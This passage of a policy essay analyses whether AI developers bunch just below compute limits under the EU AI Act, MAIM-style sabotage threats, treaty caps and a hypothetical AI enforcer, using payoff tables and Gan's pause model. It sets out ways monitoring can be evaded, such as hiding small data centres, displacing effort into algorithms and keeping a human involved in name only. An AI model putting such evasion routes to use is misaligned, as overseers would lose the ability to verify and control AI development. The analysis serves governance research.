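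The EU also counts only the compute used for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes research on ways to make a model more capable without adding to that total, including starting from an existing model and using more compute for inference. Erben and colleagues think such methods have already weakened the link between training compute and capability. If developers responded to the limit mainly by switching to these methods, there might be a small surplus of models just below 10²⁵ while capabilities kept improving.

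### Whether crossing is simply cheap

The obvious explanation for developers' behaviour is that complying with the duties above 10²⁵ FLOP costs much less than a stronger model is worth, and this is convincing for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which was 50 times the EU limit and the largest known training run at the time of the estimate. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP would have been almost two and a half years behind that trend. It would have used about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Better training methods would have made up some of the difference, but competitors could use them too.

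Chip limits create the opposite incentive. In 2023 Nvidia could not legally sell the H100 in China without a licence, but it earned billions of dollars from a chip just below the limit. The fifth clustering condition also held reasonably well, because Nvidia could keep selling a permitted chip until BIS changed the rules.

The explanation is largely untested for smaller developers. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the French company Mistral's first Large model, could get below the limit by using about a tenth less compute, which would make its model only slightly weaker. If crossing the limit puts little burden on smaller developers too, they should have little reason to make that cut.

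There are signs that the limit places some burden on developers. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. South Korea similarly tried to get its limit on enrichment changed. The Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. A developer that expects the limit to rise has less reason to shrink its model now.

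The best test of whether developers deliberately stay below the EU limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would compare the models that mid-sized developers selling in Europe planned before and after August 2026, when the Commission could start imposing fines. Chinese developers would complicate the test. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the limit, but DeepSeek was short of chips. A group of Chinese models below the limit might therefore be a result of American export controls rather than European law.

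## Whether AI developers would cluster below an AI enforcer's limits

A developer that exceeds the EU's limit takes on extra duties but may continue. Some proposals would instead stop any AI project that exceeded a limit. The enforcer might be a rival government threatening sabotage, a treaty body that caps training compute, or a very capable AI that monitors every project and halts only the forbidden ones. Nobody has tried any of these, so the only evidence is arguments and models.

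### Rival states that threaten sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and modelled its name on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, though MAIM relies on preventive attack rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help.

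In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI development, published it. Three of the conditions concern the limit. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the limit, and the enforcer must be able to monitor the limit and explain it clearly. Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets any of these three. AI's help to AI researchers should grow smoothly, so a government would struggle to say when a rival had gone too far. A model built to write better software also gets better at AI research, which makes the dangerous skill hard to single out. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after training it. Once thousands of AIs are doing research unaided, the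 enforcer might have very little time to respond.

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is unmistakable and the target usually knows who fired, but AI development has no such moment. They add that for most countries the nuclear limit is building a weapon at all, which they also call "quite clear and visible". Pakistan's unassembled bombs and Iran's years at 60 percent enrichment suggest that this limit is less clear than they claim. States have approached it in small steps too, so policing AI may be harder without being a different kind of problem.

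AI progress would also be hard to measure. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold worries that the United States might take a stock of chips meant for a national cloud service as evidence of a race to superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new design. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they would count planes or missiles.

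The threat of sabotage may be weak. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which would give China reason to hesitate before sabotaging an American project. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects more often than it ends them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

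In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse the politics of the race rather than the technology. They think the race is unlikely to cause a preventive war, and they find that a state would be more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. If developers also think such a war is unlikely, the threat of a major attack will do little to restrain them.

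Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja call tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that if a rival still misunderstood the limit, early and mild sabotage would make it clearer.

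Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter, but it deters only a government that expects to lose more than it gains by crossing the limit. Their tax example fits economists' finding that people bunch most visibly below exact limits. They also say superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, and a government that believed this might accept a lot of sabotage. MAIM would therefore probably produce little clustering, because cautious governments would stay well below the suspected trigger and ambitious ones would harden their data centres and continue.

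This would change if rivals agreed to inspections, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think mutual sabotage is stable only if governments can see a great deal of each other's projects. Each project's security would have to keep out terrorists but let in a rival's spies. Inspections are a less awkward way to get the same information, but governments would have to agree on what the inspectors should measure.

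### Treaty limits on training compute

Abecassis recommends limits that apply much earlier in AI development, to things outsiders can measure, such as chip-making and large concentrations of computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements based on controlling AI hardware. Four would ban training outright above a specified amount of compute. Aaron Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷.

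The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶, and with what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do:

| Training banned above | Compared with Grok 4 | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | one five-hundredth | about 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | one-fiftieth | about 1 month |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | twice as much | about 8 years |

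Some of the proposals add further limits. Miotti and colleagues would cap processing speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so most developers would reach the speed limit first. Scher and colleagues would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, which would block one form of displacement.

Nobody has tested how developers would respond to a ban, but a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP should produce strong clustering just below it. The leading developers have already trained far larger models, so they would all want more compute than the treaty allowed. They could calculate their own totals closely and would lose the project if they exceeded the limit. Most of their new flagship models would probably use almost exactly the permitted amount.

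That prediction applies only to developers the treaty body can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s would need years to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only days to break one of 10²⁴. The strictest proposal therefore depends on finding sites that current methods may miss. Inspectors could still monitor individual chips at declared sites. They could also track new chips, because only a handful of companies make the equipment and components for advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is likely to be the first task to become unmanageable as limits fall.

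### Why a compute limit would have to fall

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that capping training compute, even below the level developers commonly use, would not pause AI development. Better data and algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. A developer could stay at the limit for years without breaking the treaty and still reach the capability the treaty was meant to prevent.

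How long this would take depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP because its authors fear what a model trained with 10²⁷ could do. The rates in this table are illustrative:

| Compute needed for a given capability | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does what 10²⁷ did |
| --- | --- |
| Halves every year | 6.6 years |
| Falls to a third every year | 4.2 years |
| Falls to a tenth every year | 2 years |

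A cap might also slow these improvements, because researchers use large training runs to discover and test better methods, but it would probably not stop them. A treaty body would have to keep lowering the limit, and with each reduction, more of the relevant computing would be in small sites that are hard to find. The body could lower the limit more slowly if it restricted some kinds of AI research, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

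Finke warns that developers who were confident the treaty's limit would expire could spend the waiting time preparing to expand. They might lawfully collect data, train staff and sign contracts for chips. This would be threshold hedging with a known date for crossing the threshold. Finke suggests that a new organisation should decide, after a fixed initial period, what conditions would justify raising the limit, and that a country should give four months' notice before leaving. That is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and only a month longer than the notice required to leave the NPT, which gave little protection when North Korea left.

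### How breakout time can shrink during a pause

An agreement could go further and have both sides stop advancing their AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models such a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and finds that the pause gets harder to sustain even if both countries comply perfectly.

The follower in the model advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. The second accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. When research speed is constant, Gan's formula is

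catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's own research speed, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. G doesn't change during a joint pause, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating later in the pause would have more chips, so a would be higher and it would catch up faster. After 24 months of full compliance, it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

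The leader needs that time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As catch-up time shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep the chance that high:

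| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that deters cheating | Payoff after paying for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months on average to catch a cheat | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Faster monitoring costs more. Once the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after month 18.9, although neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them hasn't changed. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never reach an agreement. If it costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. Even then it may not fail, because the pause lasts 36 months and too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart.

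These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The lag is realistic, since Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The model has no false alarms and gives the follower a fixed 12 months to detect and respond to cheating by the leader, although that time should shrink as the leader's computing power grows. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in Gan's calibration a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the most advanced AI first.

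The date depends heavily on the assumptions. A two-month delay in restarting brings it forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would run past all of these dates.

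Even at the minimum level of monitoring, about two-thirds of attempts to cheat would succeed. This is sufficient in the model because a rational government wouldn't try. An enforcer worried about reckless governments would want a much better chance of stopping cheating.

The countries in Gan's model either comply or cheat, so it doesn't show how closely they would approach a limit. It does show why stopping at a limit gets more dangerous over time. Growing compute shortens the time needed to cross a limit that nobody has yet broken, as Iran's extra centrifuges did in 2013. In the model, catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so freezing the stock of chips should keep catch-up time constant, though Gan doesn't test this. Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both include caps on chip production in their proposals.

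### An AI that stops only forbidden projects

A very capable AI might measure projects much more accurately than any inspector could, by reading code, following training runs as they happened and testing models continuously. No such enforcer exists, so this part of the argument is inferred from the earlier invented example.

In that example each unit of capability is worth 10, the enforcer attacks any programme it measures above 0.6, and an attack costs the target 8. Better measurement moves the developer's best choice closer to 0.6:

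| Largest error | Best level for the developer | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 6 |

Developers cluster more tightly below the limit when the enforcer measures accurately, because they leave a safety margin only in case a bad measurement gets them attacked. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and, without an enforcer, 100 developers would choose levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. With measurement errors of 0.1, half of them stop at 0.5. With perfect measurement, 60 do what they had planned and the other 40 stop at 0.6. The accurate enforcer therefore holds back fewer developers but lets them get closer to the forbidden level.

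An accurate enforcer also makes it safer to comply. If the enforcer may mistakenly attack a developer that stays below the limit, the developer does better by crossing it only when the chance of such an attack exceeds 50 percent, compared with 37.5 percent in the original example. With an AI that halted only forbidden projects, that chance would be far below 50 percent.

How far below the limit a developer stays also depends on the penalty. If the enforcer only freezes a project at the limit and lets the developer keep what it has built, the developer has no reason to stop before the enforcer steps in. With a limit of 0.6 and measurements that are sometimes 0.1 too low, some projects will reach 0.7 before the enforcer notices. An enforcer that only freezes projects therefore needs more accurate measurements, or a lower limit, than one that punishes developers.

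### What could loosen the cluster

An enforcer could judge each project as a whole instead of setting exact limits. It might forbid dangerously capable models, however much compute they took to train. Developers would then face the problem Abecassis describes, since they can't predict a model's abilities before building it. Because of that uncertainty, they would again keep a safety margin, even if the enforcer's measurements were perfect. But developers would want to know in advance what the enforcer would allow, and if it told them, it would reveal where the limit was.

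The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on fixed limits. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called such limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An enforcer that uses judgement is less trustworthy in this respect, because developers can't check its decisions against a published number.

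Judging intent would discourage clustering more directly, because the enforcer could treat closeness to the limit as evidence that a developer plans to cross it. In the example with perfect measurement, a developer gains 1 by moving from 0.5 to 0.6. If the enforcer attacks developers in that range more than one time in eight, the move isn't worthwhile, so they stop at 0.5 and cluster at the edge of the suspicious range instead of dispersing. Judging intent also brings back the danger Iran faced of being attacked for what others thought it meant to do.

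A penalty that rises gradually would spread developers out more. Suppose the enforcer replaces the sudden attack with a penalty of 25 × (level − 0.4)² on everything above 0.4. A developer that gains 5 from each unit of capability then stops at 0.5, one that gains 10 stops at 0.6, and one that gains 15 stops at 0.7. The developer that most wants capability goes furthest, and it may be the one the enforcer most wants to stop. Adding an absolute ban at 0.6 would stop it there, along with every other developer that gains 10 or more. Gradual penalties can therefore reduce clustering, but an enforcer that must rule out some level completely will still have some developers just below it.

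Developers also have to believe they are safe below the limit. A very powerful enforcer could later lower the limit or start attacking projects that comply. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country may break its promises once it is far stronger, because the penalty would be small compared with the gain. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, such as hardware that prevents an AI from having certain abilities. They find that full reassurance is hard when everyone knows one country will become dominant, but that reassurance is easier when rivals are unsure, because rivals only need enough confidence to decide against a preventive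 war.

Both problems would apply to an AI enforcer. Whoever controlled it could change its instructions, and retraining could change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Developers that doubted its restraint might not be able to cross the limit under near-perfect surveillance, but they could try to prevent anyone from building the enforcer. Burdette and Demelash's finding is relevant because a country with a monopoly on very capable AI would be best placed to build an AI enforcer, and might use force to keep that monopoly.

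Sudden jumps in capability could prevent developers from stopping near the limit. If each new model adds 0.25, a developer at 0.5 must either stay there or jump to 0.75, so it can't stop at 0.59. Jumps would therefore widen the gap below the limit, but they would also take developers further past it when they crossed. If real danger began at 0.8, an enforcer that couldn't stop a training run halfway would have to set the limit no higher than 0.55. Accelerating progress creates a similar problem. At full speed, Gan's leader takes about 15 months to get halfway from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only three more to finish. A developer waiting at the halfway point would therefore seem far from the end even though it could get there in three months.

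Displacement is the hardest of these effects to prevent, even for an accurate enforcer. If an AI enforcer measured training compute perfectly, developers would still move their effort into data, algorithms and further training of old models. If it banned fully automated AI research, they might keep a person involved in name only. An enforcer that understood the projects it was watching could stop these workarounds as they appeared, but it would have much more trouble with preparation that also serves other purposes. A company that builds data centres for ordinary customers also shortens its breakout time, just as a country's reactor-fuel plants increase its nuclear latency.

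### Close to the limit or out of sight

Many developers just below a limit would be dangerous, because any of them might cross it quickly. But a limit strict or frightening enough to keep them further away could drive some into secrecy, as the bombing of Osirak did with Iraq's programme. In the example, crossing the limit is still worth 2 after an attack, while stopping at the limit is worth ten times the limit. If the enforcer sets the limit below 0.2, crossing is therefore the better choice even when detection is certain. A developer with some chance of hiding would choose to cross at a higher limit than that.

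To compare the two dangers with invented numbers, suppose 20 developers sit openly at the limit, each has a 1 percent chance of trying to cross it in a given year, and the enforcer stops nine attempts in ten. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent a year. Now suppose a stricter policy makes 15 of them safe but drives the other five into hiding. Each of the five has a 5 percent chance of trying in a given year, and the enforcer stops only three attempts in ten because it can't see them well. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 16 percent a year. The smaller group is more dangerous because the enforcer usually finds out too late.

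The advantage of openness depends on the enforcer having time to act. If breakout time fell so far that the enforcer could stop none of the 20, their risk would rise to 18 percent, slightly higher than that of the hidden five. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, as Gan's shrinking catch-up time suggests. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

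The calculation also treats each developer's attempt as independent, but all 20 could cross the limit at about the same time if the enforcer broke down or the governments behind it fell out. An enforcer that expects clustering should therefore set its limit far enough below the point of real danger that it could still respond if every developer at the limit crossed it at once.

The enforcer could also reward openness by setting a higher limit for declared projects than for undeclared ones. If the limit were 0.6 for declared projects and 0.3 for undeclared ones, declaring would be worth 3 to a developer that meant to comply. Israel offered no such benefit, since it bombed both Iraq's declared reactor and Syria's undeclared one.
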